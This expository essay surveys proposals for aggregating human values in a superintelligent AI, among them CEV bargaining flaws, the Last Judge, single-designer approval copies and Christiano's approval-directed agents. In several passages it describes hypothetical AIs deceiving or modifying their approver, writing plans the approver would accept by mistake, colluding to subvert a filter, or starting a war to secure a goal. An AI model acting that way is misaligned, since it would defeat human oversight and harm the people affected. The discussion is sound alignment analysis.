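Bostrom's remedy is to have the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Any group might then lose to any other, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord (2021) also recommend this arrangement in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, though they point out that it would fail in a real parliament, whose members would eventually notice the deception.

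They don't want to call their method "random dictator", because the delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. That is fair when the negotiation succeeds. If it fails, the delegates vote for their own favourites and expect a lottery to pick one of them. The delegates judge every deal against that prospect, so *random-dictator baseline* is an accurate name for it.

### How a wish to do harm becomes bargaining power

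Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) calls this version "PCEV", for parliamentarian CEV. He assumes every delegate represents their person perfectly, so that any problem must come from the bargaining. To avoid circular preferences between separate decisions, he has the parliament vote only once, on what AI to build next.

A tiny group of fanatics considers everyone else a heretic and wants the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They want this for its own sake, not as a threat to get something else. Without a deal, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates believe that this vote has some chance of winning, and the punishment would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is worse than the certainty of a lesser one. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain. So almost everybody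 votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment can be horrific if the AI can think of something much worse. In Cederborg's version, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. A reviewer of the post thought such figures had distracted some readers, and suggested that the same problem could appear with five people, one of them a sadist, and a choice between cake and spanking.

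An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Of ten people, nine are ordinary and one wants the other nine harmed. The AI can bring about one of three worlds.

| World | Each ordinary person | The tenth person |
|---|---|---|
| N: a good life for the nine | 10 | 0 |
| F: the tenth person's favourite | −1,000 | 10 |
| C: a compromise | −50 | 8 |

If they can't agree, each of them has a one in ten chance of deciding alone. The ordinary people would choose N and the tenth would choose F, so their expected results are:

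ordinary person: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91

tenth person: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

Everyone prefers C to this lottery, since the nine get −50 instead of −91 and the tenth person gets 8 instead of 1. The tenth rejects N because 0 is worse than 1, and the nine reject F. C is therefore the only one of the three worlds that all ten accept, even though it makes nine of them miserable. If the nine had known that the world with the most votes would win, they could have voted for N and got it.

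The delegates might do better if they could agree on a lottery between worlds, or on a milder form of C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, to predict such deals. It picks the deal that makes the product of everyone's gains over the default as large as possible, with each gain weighted by that party's share of influence. If C happens with probability q and N otherwise, an ordinary person gains 101 − 60q over the default and the tenth gains 8q − 1, so the rule maximises

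(101 − 60q)⁹ × (8q − 1)

The best value of q is about 0.28, which gives each ordinary person −6.9 on average and the tenth person 2.2. That is much better for the nine than C, but far worse than the 10 they would get from N.

The tenth person's power also grows with the harm he wants to do. If F were worth −6,000 to each ordinary person instead of −1,000, the Nash rule would choose C for certain, and he would get 8 instead of 2.2.

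Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital makes the same point with trolls who are 1% of the population and would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, everyone else expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 from the lottery. They would prefer an empty future, so the trolls can demand the entire future in exchange for doing no harm.

The smaller the group of fanatics, the worse their threat must be for the others to prefer C. One fanatic among eight billion people has only a 1 in 8 billion chance of winning the lottery, so his favourite world would have to be worth about −480 billion to each of the others. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, a lone fanatic may have very little power. Cederborg's argument therefore depends on how badly an AI could hurt people and on how many people would still want to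 hurt others after extrapolation, though they needn't be anywhere near a majority.

Adding up utilities can avoid this trap, but only with suitable scales. If the numbers in the table are already comparable, N wins easily, with a total of 90 against −442 for C. But scaling everybody from 0 to 1 changes the result. An ordinary person's scale has to stretch from −1,000 to 10, which puts C at 0.94, almost as good as N at 1. C then wins with a total of 9 × 0.94 + 0.8 ≈ 9.27, against 9 for N. If F had never been available, N would have won by 9 to 1. Including F as an option makes the nine look nearly indifferent between N and C, which is a particularly bad failure of Arrow's independence condition.

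### Choosing another default

Designers could start the bargaining from a different default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several for moral theories. One gives every party the worst outcome it could get, and another is "doing nothing". The table applies them to the ten people, assuming everyone scores doing nothing as 0.

| Default | Value to each ordinary person | Value to the tenth | Worlds nobody would reject | Deal under the Nash rule |
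|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | −91 | 1 | C | 28% chance of C, otherwise N |
| Everyone's worst outcome | −1,000 | 0 | N, C and F | C for certain |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | N | 1.7% chance of C, otherwise N |

Starting from everyone's worst outcome helps the tenth person even more than the lottery does, because the others would lose so much without a deal. The harmless default removes most of his bargaining power. C now leaves the nine worse off than no deal would, so they can refuse it, and the tenth has no reason to object to N. The Nash rule still gives him a small concession because it requires everyone to gain something, but the nine get 9 each on average.

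The harmless default works here because the tenth person is indifferent between N and the AI doing nothing. If he hated seeing the others happy and scored N at −1, each of the three worlds would leave somebody worse off than if the AI did nothing. An AI restricted to these worlds, and to changes that leave nobody worse off, would then have to do nothing.

Cederborg makes this objection to a proposal that keeps the lottery but allows delegates to vote only for such changes. He argues that in a population of billions, every possible action, including inaction, makes things worse for somebody. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he describes people who would consider any world worse if an unethical AI had ever decided its fate. A fanatic might consider an AI unethical if it doesn't punish heretics. The objection is strongest when it concerns people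 whom no benefit could compensate. Others might accept an AI they disliked if it gave them enough of something else, although the rest of the population would then be giving something up to reward their hostility.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. It could mean today's world, or what would happen if nobody built this AI. Suppose another project would then build an AI that kills everyone, and ordinary people score this at −200. They would accept C again, since −50 is better than −200. If the tenth person also scored his own death at −200, he would have as much to lose as they do, and the Nash rule would choose N. But if he didn't mind dying, he would regain his advantage. Designers who choose the second definition therefore have to predict a future that their project is meant to prevent.

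They could also drop the lottery and let the most popular option win. That would protect the nine people in the example, but a united 51% of humanity could then impose any choice on the other 49%.

### Letting people refuse wishes about themselves

Cederborg doesn't think a better default would be enough. He thinks the underlying problem is that an AI can adopt wishes about Steve without giving Steve any real say in which ones. He proposes that the AI count a wish about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. The rule protects everyone else in the same way.

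This rule removes the tenth person's wish to hurt the others before the bargaining starts. If he wants nothing else from these three worlds, he has no reason to vote for F or hold out for C, and all ten can agree on N. This works even with the random-dictator baseline, because no one who won the lottery would do anything terrible.

Cederborg argues that an AI with this protection no longer does what the group wants. In his example, Dave enjoys cracking his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it, while billions of other people want the AI to change him so that he stops enjoying it. Everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any wider view about personal freedom. An AI that serves the group would change Dave, which the protection would prevent. Whether an AI with the protection falls outside CEV depends on how broadly one defines CEV, since people's extrapolated wishes might include a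 wish for it. But the example does show that a group's wishes don't guarantee this protection.

The protection also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which wishes are about Steve. If Steve wants to own every forest on Earth, other people's wish to share the forests is partly about him, and he wouldn't approve of it. If he is violent, their wish to restrain him is even more clearly about him. The AI could count their wish for their own safety and try to protect them without touching Steve, but it can't always keep people's lives so separate when space and resources are limited.

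People can also disagree about what counts as "concern for well-being". An inquisitor who wants to torture Steve may believe that the torture will save his soul. Extrapolation should correct that belief if it is false, but some disagreements about what is good for Steve could remain. A group that was certain it knew best might then satisfy the first part of Cederborg's rule even if Steve objected.

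The rule also doesn't clearly protect anyone outside the reference group. It would block the creation of the tormented minds in Cederborg's example if the fanatics wanted them to hurt heretics. But if someone wanted to create suffering minds and had no interest in their effect on anyone alive today, the wish might not count as being about any person whose approval the AI needs.

A broader remedy is to give less weight to everyone's wishes about other people, or to ignore them completely. Harsanyi wanted to leave out clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, before adding up utilities. This requires judging which wishes are antisocial. Ignoring all wishes about others avoids that judgement, but discards parents' wishes for their children and any concern for strangers. Animals, which have no delegates of their own, would lose the protection that, according to Arbital, they would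 get from people who care about them.

The effect of giving these wishes less weight depends on the combining rule. In the sum that scaled everyone from 0 to 1, counting the tenth person's wishes at half strength lowers the total for C from 9.27 to about 8.87, so N wins with 9. Under bargaining, the same reduction changes nothing, because halving all his numbers doesn't change their order or his attitude to risk. He would still choose F if he won the lottery, and he would still prefer C to the lottery and the lottery to N. If he also had wishes about his own life, the reduction could make him more willing to give up his cruelty in exchange for something else. If he had no other wishes, the AI would have to ignore his hostility completely to remove his bargaining power.

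## Who writes the rule, who is counted and who can veto

Someone has to write any rule for combining people's wishes, including one that leaves out hostile wishes. Before the AI extrapolates anyone's wishes, a few people have to write the initial dynamic, choose the reference group and decide whether anyone can stop the result. These choices give them power over everyone else, however fair the combining rule is.

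### Why the programmers shouldn't extrapolate only themselves

Yudkowsky calls the programmers of such an AI "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. Critics asked how he could call equal votes fair when someone else might think it fair to own the whole world. Yudkowsky asks what they would advise instead, and says he will delete their own names from the advice before he reads it. They therefore have to recommend a general policy rather than ask for the world themselves, and few would recommend giving it to whoever asks.

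Yudkowsky applies a similar test to himself. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have the skill to build a safe AI and are afraid of ruining the future by mistake. They might wonder what they would tell an atheist American Jew in the same position. That person would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could save him from errors he doesn't know he is making. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and then to include the whole world, because they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so he follows it himself.

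This argument will persuade builders who accept that they could be badly wrong, but it won't persuade Dennis. Yudkowsky also admits he doesn't know whether the cautious projects would agree with one another.

He also wants to give people no reason to fight over the AI. In an Arbital example, Alice tries to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition rather than Bob's. Carol would agree only if she expected Alice's volition to be closer to her own, and then she might as well ask for her own to count too. The obvious compromise is to extrapolate everyone's volition.

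Yudkowsky doesn't want to settle humanity's future himself, either. When a questioner worried that CEV could override people's basic rights, he replied that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He won't write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, but he guesses that humankind would put one into whatever replaces it.

### Can the procedure outgrow its authors?

Before the initial dynamic runs, its designers must decide whose wishes count and how many people have to agree. The dynamic can later replace itself, but those choices govern how it selects the replacement.

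Suppose 70% of extrapolated volitions favour giving every person a separate AI, and 30% favour keeping a single AI for everybody. If the designers let a simple majority rewrite the procedure, people get separate AIs, and in Yudkowsky's view they can never go back. If the designers require 75%, the single AI stays. The AI follows its rules faithfully in both cases, so the outcome depends on the threshold the designers chose. Humanity's volition can't set that threshold beforehand, because the AI needs the threshold to work out what humanity's volition is.

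Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices may have a huge effect, but says a bird singing outside their window may have one too. The comparison is fair for accidents, since nobody can use a bird to get a particular result. It doesn't cover a designer who expects a 70% majority for something they dislike and sets the threshold at 75%, presenting it as a technical detail. Publishing the rules before anyone can forecast the results would make this kind of manipulation harder.

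### The case for extrapolating only the builders

In forum debates about CEV in 2011 and 2012, several participants thought the builders should extrapolate only themselves, or a small team they trusted. They argued partly that your own volition already includes as much concern for strangers as you would want. They also worried that billions of people might agree on very little. If the AI needs nearly everyone's agreement, a minority who think death is good for people could stop it from curing ageing. If it needs much less, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. A few people with similar views would agree on more, so the AI could do more for them.

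Starting with a small team might also be safer. The builders know their own views and their colleagues' views, but not those of strangers. If an early method of extrapolation changed people less than it should, a team that already wanted to treat strangers well would still produce a tolerable AI, which could then help to develop a better method. A team of religious extremists might produce an AI that acted like a vengeful god and had no interest in further reflection.

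However, agreement within a team can come from shared mistakes. In the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a forum post by Wei Dai, one commenter compares people to calculators that are each faulty in a different way. On this view, someone who wants the correct answer can learn more by examining many calculators than by trusting only their own. The commenter adds that if this is right, an AI that extrapolated him alone should discover it and study everybody else. Starting with him alone protects him if the argument is wrong, but other people are then included only if his volition includes them.

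A team is also not clearly easier to predict than a whole population, which may be more predictable than any one of its members.

A bigger problem is that the same argument applies within the team. If the members should leave out strangers because strangers may want different things, the leader should leave out the other members for the same reason. An argument for counting only a trusted group can therefore become an argument for counting only one person, probably whoever has the most control over the project.

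The builders have a practical reason to include strangers, who might otherwise try to stop them. But this reason weakens if strangers lose the power to resist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the many human helpers it would need today. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties built into them. A head of government or a company executive might then choose whose volition counts, and a refusal by the programmers to help would matter less.

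### A judge who can only say stop

Designers who start CEV without looking at its predicted outcome may miss a fatal mistake, but if they look, they may be tempted to change a result they dislike. Arbital's example is again the ancient Greeks, who would be horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle if they looked. If they refused on principle to look, they might miss a design error that would turn their world into paperclips.

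The *Last Judge* is a compromise in which one person sees the predicted outcome once and answers 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else, so they can't use the answer to adjust the result. Arbital suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Looking could itself be dangerous, since the predicted future might contain something that manipulates the judge's mind.

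Yudkowsky would let programmers stop the AI but not steer it. Until the AI has started permanently, they may abandon it or let a judge do so. He argues that this leaves humanity no worse off than before, which assumes that nobody else is about to build something worse. Once CEV is running, changing its course would amount to taking over the world.

A veto gives less power than a free choice, and Yudkowsky measures the difference in bits. Someone who can choose among n outcomes has log₂ n bits of influence, so a single yes-or-no decision gives one bit. He would let programmers try about three designs (1.6 bits) but would be extremely reluctant to let them try sixteen (4 bits).

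A judge who can veto repeatedly can end up choosing the outcome. Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of producing an outcome that the judge secretly wants. If the programmers start again after every veto, the judge's chance of getting that outcome rises to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% with three designs and 81% with sixteen.

A judge can also influence the outcome without refusing anything. Suppose people's volitions favour world A, which is worth 10 to them, over world B, which is worth 6. The judge would reject A on religious grounds, and the resulting shutdown would be worth 0. If the AI takes the judge's views into account, it will offer B, and everyone else will get 6 instead of 10 because of one person's religion. If it ignores those views, it will offer A, the judge will refuse, and everybody will get 0.

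Even an honest judge would find the job hard. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many abolitionists would have welcomed the end of slavery but recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify us, so horror alone can't be a reason to refuse. He wants an unusually tolerant and broad-minded judge, but the programmers would probably choose that person.

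Thomas Cederborg, who criticised the bargaining version of CEV, also argues that adding a Last Judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. A judge can only reject outcomes. If the bargaining produced a world in which fanatics punish everyone else and the judge rejected it, the designers would still have only the rule that produced it. If the judge made a mistake, or an impatient team left the judge out, nothing else would protect people from that rule.

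### Asking the people who built it

The Last Judge is one living person with present-day opinions. Arbital describes another check, which uses the extrapolated volitions of everyone who contributed to the project. It is meant for a situation in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, want a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The contributors would regret having built an AI that brought this about. The check works as follows:

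1. The AI works out everyone's CEV as if nobody were going to check it.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, with more weight for those who contributed more. Their combined volition can accept or reject everyone's CEV, but can't amend it.
3. If the contributors' volition accepts, the AI runs everyone's CEV. If not, the AI works out a fallback. It starts again with all living humans, but removes the parts of their decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
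4. The contributors' volition votes on the fallback. If it rejects this too, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI predicts the contributors' verdict, so they never see the result. In the first step, it removes any concern that extrapolated people have about the check, so that they don't change their wishes to please the contributors. It also stops the contributors' volition from rejecting everyone's CEV merely because the fallback would suit it better, so the verdict depends only on whether the result is too horrible to allow.

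Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, since someone who would have shut everyone else out has little reason to complain when others shut out that part of him. But the filter may miss people who do harm with good intentions, such as the inquisitor who would torture Steve to save Steve's soul. The filter also somewhat resembles the weighting by wisdom and kindness that Yudkowsky called taking over the world by proxy, though it is milder because it uses a single criterion and applies only after a rejection.

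The weights could give one person control of the check. If Fred paid for most of the project and the AI measures contributions by what they achieved, his volition might outweigh all the others. He would then decide between everyone's CEV, the fallback and a shutdown, though he still couldn't design the future. That three-way choice would give him the 1.6 bits of influence that Yudkowsky allows the programmers. Arbital also mentions measuring what people did against what they could have done, which would favor a poor volunteer who gave up a lot.

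### Why only humans now alive?

Arbital's reference group is everyone alive today, weighted equally. This group is easy to describe and includes everyone who could object to being left out. A commenter on Arbital doubts that the choice is as obvious as it looks. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their current influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations.

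The same commenter points out that equal weights are an odd way to avoid conflict. Someone who could block the project today has a reason to do so unless it gives them enough influence, and equal weights would reduce almost every researcher, investor and regulator to one vote in eight billion. The AI might make everyone so rich that most people wouldn't mind, but some people want incompatible things for the whole world, and no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

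Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out animals. Including them might be a mistake and hard to undo, whereas people's extrapolated wishes can add them later if that would be right. Animals might also have appalling extrapolated wishes, such as ruling over other animals and making them suffer. Finally, other people might think it unfair to build in vegans' views from the start, so vegans should have to use some of their own influence to protect animals.

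Arbital points out that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out everyone except the contributors. The case for drawing the line at humans therefore rests mainly on the third, and on the fact that animals can't help the project, permit it or get angry about it. Babies and tribes that have never heard of AI can't do these things either, yet Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence, though much of this argument applies to animals too.

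In 2023, the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which would directly take account of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer. Ordinary CEV would protect these beings only if enough humans wanted to protect them. Moret argues that including them directly would greatly reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

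It is hard to say what a mouse would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether the result would still be a mouse. Human babies raise the same problem. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, and that an AI extrapolating the baby alone might turn it into a strange "super-infant". He expects other people's wishes to prevent this. Including a being in the reference group therefore doesn't guarantee that extrapolation will benefit it, and animals might gain more from humans who care about their welfare than from having their own wishes extrapolated.

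The dead are easier to extrapolate in principle, since their wishes were human ones. Some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, even contributed by writing about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. Arbital leaves the dead out because they can't protest and the living can choose to include them. The AI can't simply count future people before it decides what to do, because its actions partly determine which of them will exist.

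All these replies rely on the first group to admit others later, but that group could also shrink. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might rewrite the procedure to count only themselves.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

Equal weights also give people a reason to increase their numbers. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is set in 2045, a week before a rival institute starts CEV. Dr. Evil can scan his brain and store it as a computer emulation. If the AI counts emulations as people, a trillion copies of him would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but near-identical files compress extremely well. So that the AI counts the copies separately, he gives each a unique experience before storing it.

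A voting panel is open to a similar attack with fake copies, but Dr. Evil's copies are real emulations of a real person. Dr. Evil's attack might still fail if each copy wants to rule the world himself, because their ambitions would conflict. It succeeds if they all want the same kind of world and don't mind which of them is in charge.

The AI could not easily correct the problem afterwards either. One commenter proposed that it commit to deleting anyone's trillion copies, so that nobody would bother to make them. Wei Dai asked whose wishes this would serve, given that Dr. Evil already had 99% of the weight, and the commenter withdrew the idea. The same problem could arise without bad intentions if a scientist copied himself trillions of times to test different hypotheses and CEV started before he had merged the copies.

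One repair commenters suggested was for the AI to give less weight to minds that closely resemble one another. If Dr. Evil counts as 1, his first copy as 1/10, the next as 1/100 and so on, together they never count for more than 10/9 of a person. But ordinary people can resemble one another too. The AI would have to decide whether identical twins deserve less than two votes, and one commenter feared that close-knit cultures would count for little while people with severe mental illness counted for a lot. Dr. Evil could also get around this by giving his copies different tastes in music but the same political aims.

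Another suggestion was to weight each person by their hours of unique experience. Someone with 300,000 hours (about 34 years) would get full weight, and a copy with one new hour would get 1/300,000 of that. The commenter who raised this thought that ten trillion such copies would still overwhelm humanity, but they would count as only about 33 million people. To match eight billion people, each of Dr. Evil's trillion copies would need about 2,400 hours, or 100 days, of unique experience. His emulations run very slowly, so this change would at least make the attack take much more computing time.

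The AI could instead count only people born before a certain date. That would exclude new copies, but somebody has to choose the date. Some groups are large today because they had many children, or because their ancestors killed their rivals, and it isn't clear why a cut-off should accept those gains and refuse Dr. Evil's. One commenter suggested ignoring only deliberate changes in numbers. Another replied that nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians because Rome wiped out Carthage. A cut-off also wouldn't stop Dr. Evil from gaining influence by killing everyone who disagrees with him, unless the AI had good enough records to extrapolate the victims.

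A more cautious version starts with biological adults who have never been copied, and lets their CEV decide whom to add. Its proposer would at first leave out children, the mentally ill and people conceived by IVF. Others objected that nobody can define mental illness precisely enough, that children know things about their needs that adults have forgotten, and that such a list would encourage prejudice. The proposer answered that the first group could soon admit anyone left out by mistake, but a trillion copies let in by mistake would outvote any attempt to remove them. That is a good reason to start with a small group, but the people left out would have no say in whether they are admitted.

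Another proposal was to ask everybody, including the copies, which weights are fair, on the assumption that Dr. Evil's copies wouldn't care about fairness. But a thoroughly evil copy might sincerely believe that it is fair for Dr. Evil to rule. The last suggestion was to extrapolate a small panel of moral philosophers and let them set the weights for everyone else. The panel would only need to judge fairly how much each person should count, and wouldn't have to share humanity's values. When asked who would choose the philosophers, the proposer named the institute building the AI and said that in the end you have to trust someone.

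## A copy of the designer as the approver

An AI that asks only one person for permission doesn't need to determine how much weight to give copies, babies or animals, or to extrapolate that person's volition. A short proposal of this kind appeared in *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong thread from March 2011, and several objections to it also apply to later designs.

In the game, readers proposed a goal for an AI as precisely as they could, and others explained how a superhuman intelligence with that goal would cause a disaster. One entry was an AI that would put $100 in a bank account and then shut down. Someone replied that even if the AI was 99.9% sure of succeeding, it might start a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere, because that would make success slightly more likely. The host warned that a goal could be unsafe even if nobody in the thread found a flaw in it.

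### Asking before acting

A participant called Alexandros entered the rule "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of" and invited the others to refute it. With Fred as the designer, the procedure is:

1. The builders make an emulation of Fred and keep it as an isolated component of the AI.
2. The AI works out a plan and submits it to the copy.
3. The copy accepts or refuses the plan.
4. The AI carries out the plan only if the copy has accepted it.

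Alexandros based this loosely on the idea that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. The AI might consider making a plan so complicated that Fred accepts it by mistake, or altering Fred so that he accepts anything. But the AI would have to submit either idea to Fred as a plan, and he would refuse.

This protection works only if the AI submits its plan to deceive Fred for his approval. He will refuse a plan to "write a proposal that Fred can't follow", but if the AI writes and submits such a proposal without first asking him, he sees only the proposal. To protect himself, he would also have to approve how the AI thinks.

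### Does asking need permission?

A participant called Larifari pointed out that an AI that took the rule literally would never do anything, because asking for approval is itself an action, so each request would first need its own approval. If the designers allowed exceptions, Larifari expected the AI to find one that let it modify the designer. Alexandros suggested making "ask for approval" the only action the AI may take without permission.

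That solves the problem for the request itself, but not for the computing that comes before it. In the same discussion, the participant cousin_it asked whether Fred would also have to check all the computing needed to make a plan. If so, the regress returns, because the AI must compute something before it can ask about its next computation. Alexandros repeated the suggestion about pre-approved requests but wasn't sure it solved this problem.

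Designers could exempt all thinking and require approval only for effects outside the computer. The AI could then start, but it could also use its unsupervised thinking to find proposals that Fred would wrongly accept. It could do this without intending to, because a search through enough plans might turn up one whose wording changes Fred's mind, as cousin_it also warned.

Another participant, Mass_Driver, thought "plan of action" was the weak part of the proposal, because the AI has to know what a plan is and when to submit one. Suppose Fred wants a garden. If the AI submits every payment and email separately, he can't easily see where they lead, and harmless-looking steps may add up to something he would have refused. If it submits "make a garden", he has approved almost none of the details. The participant atucker suggested that people should approve the rules by which the AI makes plans,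 which might be easier to understand than the details of each plan.

### The copy's life inside the machine

The first reply to Alexandros described switching on the AI and discovering that you were the copy, having to answer its stupid questions forever. Alexandros had expected some concern about the copy's feelings but suggested that the stakes outweighed them. Another reply also called this a problem, but much better than a universe of paperclips.

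The participant purpleposeidon thought the designer would agree to a change that made the copy enjoy answering questions. Another participant, jimrandomh, objected that this was a fundamental change and asked how anyone could be sure it would leave the copy's values intact. A designer might therefore weaken the safeguard out of kindness, by accepting a change whose effects nobody fully understands.

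The designer might instead accept a copy that answers one question and then stops existing. Giles, another participant, had assumed that the AI would start a new copy for each decision, but noticed that every copy might have to listen to an account of everything the AI had done so far. Suppose the AI needs a minute to describe each earlier decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the briefings would take

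0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999 = 499,500 minutes

or about 347 days of the copies' experience. Shorter briefings would save time, but the AI would have to choose what to leave out. In return, no copy would live long enough to go mad or get used to a gradual change, which is also the advantage of QACI's separate days.

### If the designer is Stalin

The same comment by purpleposeidon ended by imagining that the designer turns out to be Stalin and saying that the design sounded like "1-person CEV". This is a fair objection to having a single approver, because everyone else's safety depends on the designer's character and nobody else can refuse a plan. The self-protection works equally well for any designer, good or bad. Stalin might refuse a pill that made him kind, just as Gandhi would refuse one that made him a murderer.

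The comparison with CEV is less exact about extrapolation, because a copy of Stalin would judge plans with his present suspicions and hatreds. The copy gets neither the security nor the reflection that Habryka argues might make a cruel ruler kinder. Fred also can't assume that the design will include all the concern for others that he would have on reflection, because his copy has only his present concern.

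Asking an accurate copy of the present Fred avoids one risk of extrapolating him, which is that the AI might invent a wiser Fred who wants something strange.

A later entry in the thread replaced the designer with copies of many people who vote.

### Approving the goal once

Another variant in *The Friendly AI Game* kept a single simulated human but required approval of a goal instead of every action. At first, the AI follows temporary limits on its behaviour, which the proposer called "Interim Friendliness". Within those limits, it looks for a definition of a safe goal that a "Proxy Judge" would be very likely to approve, then adopts that definition permanently.

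The simplest Proxy Judge is a simulation of a person, such as someone with a very high IQ or a randomly chosen healthy adult. The judge could also be a simulation of the board of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. It can also fill gaps in an unfinished design. If the designers want the AI to improve on human decision-making but can't describe it exactly, the AI can propose an exact description and submit it to the judge.

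This avoids endless questions and lets the judge spend a long time on the one that matters. But the judge has to assess a definition that will cover every future situation, and can't withdraw approval after seeing what the AI does with it. Participants objected that the AI needed only one argument that would "hack the mind of one simulated human", or that the judge might forget to consider something. The temporary limits must also hold while a very capable AI searches for a definition, so designers still have to write at least one list of restrictions by hand.

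Another participant complained that the judge and the limits were so vague that anyone could adjust them to rule out any disaster that came up, and asked the proposer for specifics. Such adjustments would prevent only the disasters people had thought of, and they resemble the repeated attempts at CEV that Arbital warns against.

### The action with the highest rating

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an agent that asks about its next action and has no final goal for anyone to approve. *Approval directed agents* calls the person whose judgement guides it the overseer. If Fred is the overseer, the agent chooses

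a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a)]

R(a) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Fred would give action a if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it. E averages over the agent's uncertainty about that rating, and argmaxₐ picks the action with the highest average. The agent usually predicts the rating without asking Fred, so he can oversee many agents with little effort.

Because the agent is uncertain, the choice of ratings matters. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If Fred always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If Fred instead gives the detour 0.995 in either case, because it adds only a little time, the agent takes the detour. Fred therefore has to rate how bad each mistake would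 be, and a scale from 0 to 1 leaves little room to rate small inconveniences alongside possible deaths. Christiano also suggests that he could give crossing a high rating only if the agent itself knows that the bridge is safe.

### A veto and a rating lead to different plans

Alexandros's copy only filters plans, so something else has to generate them and choose among those that remain. One participant's only objection to the entry was that the AI wouldn't do anything, which is true if it has no other goal. If it has a goal G, it picks the plan that scores highest on G among those Fred accepts. Christiano's agent has no separate G and picks the plan with the highest expected rating.

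An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An AI has to protect Fred's village from floods, and Fred accepts any plan he would rate at 0.5 or more.

| Plan | Score on the AI's goal | Fred's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the next village instead | 10 | 0.1 |
| Build a dam that ruins Steve's farm | 9 | 0.6 |
| Raise the river banks | 6 | 0.9 |
| Use a new drainage system with a flaw Fred overlooks | 3 | 0.95 |

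The filter blocks the first plan, so the AI builds the dam, the plan that best serves its own goal among those Fred can tolerate. An AI that maximises Fred's rating installs the faulty drainage. Without that option, it would raise the banks, which Fred prefers to the dam.

A filter therefore allows plans that are barely acceptable, while a rating maximiser picks the plan Fred likes best, even if he likes it by mistake. Fred's mistakes can harm him under either design. A filter can also reject every plan and leave the AI idle. A rating maximiser always picks something, so designers have to include "do nothing" or "ask the real Fred" among its options.

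### An overseer with assistants

An agent guided by Fred's ratings does only what looks good to both of them. If it plays chess, it makes the moves Fred would approve of after a few hours' thought, which may not be the best moves. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by letting Fred rate small steps, such as which lines of play the agent should examine, and by letting the agent help him.

When Fred considers an action, he can consult another instance of the agent. Fred's ratings guide that instance too, and he can use further instances to rate its advice. A weak agent can therefore help Fred oversee a slightly better one, which can then help him oversee one that is better still. This requires Fred to recognise good help at every stage.

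Christiano turned this into a training procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. A learning system called A proposes each action. In 99% of cases the system takes the action at once. In the other 1%, a second learning system, B, decides whether to challenge it, and the system takes the action if B doesn't. If B does, a human operator works with assistants of the same kind to score both the proposal and the challenge, and A then proposes a new action.

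A and B each receive +1 or −1 for a challenged proposal, while B gets 0 if it stays silent. If B thinks a challenge has probability p of being justified, its expected score for making one is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so it challenges when p is above one half. Out of 100,000 actions, B would see about 1,000, and the operator would judge only those that B challenged. A doesn't know which actions B will see, so training should teach it to behave as if the operator might judge any of them. But most actions go ahead without review. Unlike Alexandros's copy, the operator therefore can't be relied on to stop a disastrous action before it happens.

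Christiano's procedure depends on the hope that the system can explain its choices, that an operator with assistants can judge those explanations, and that the system can't learn to subvert the judging. He had earlier suggested passing the output of A and B through a less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because A and B might learn to communicate with the filter, which he called a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

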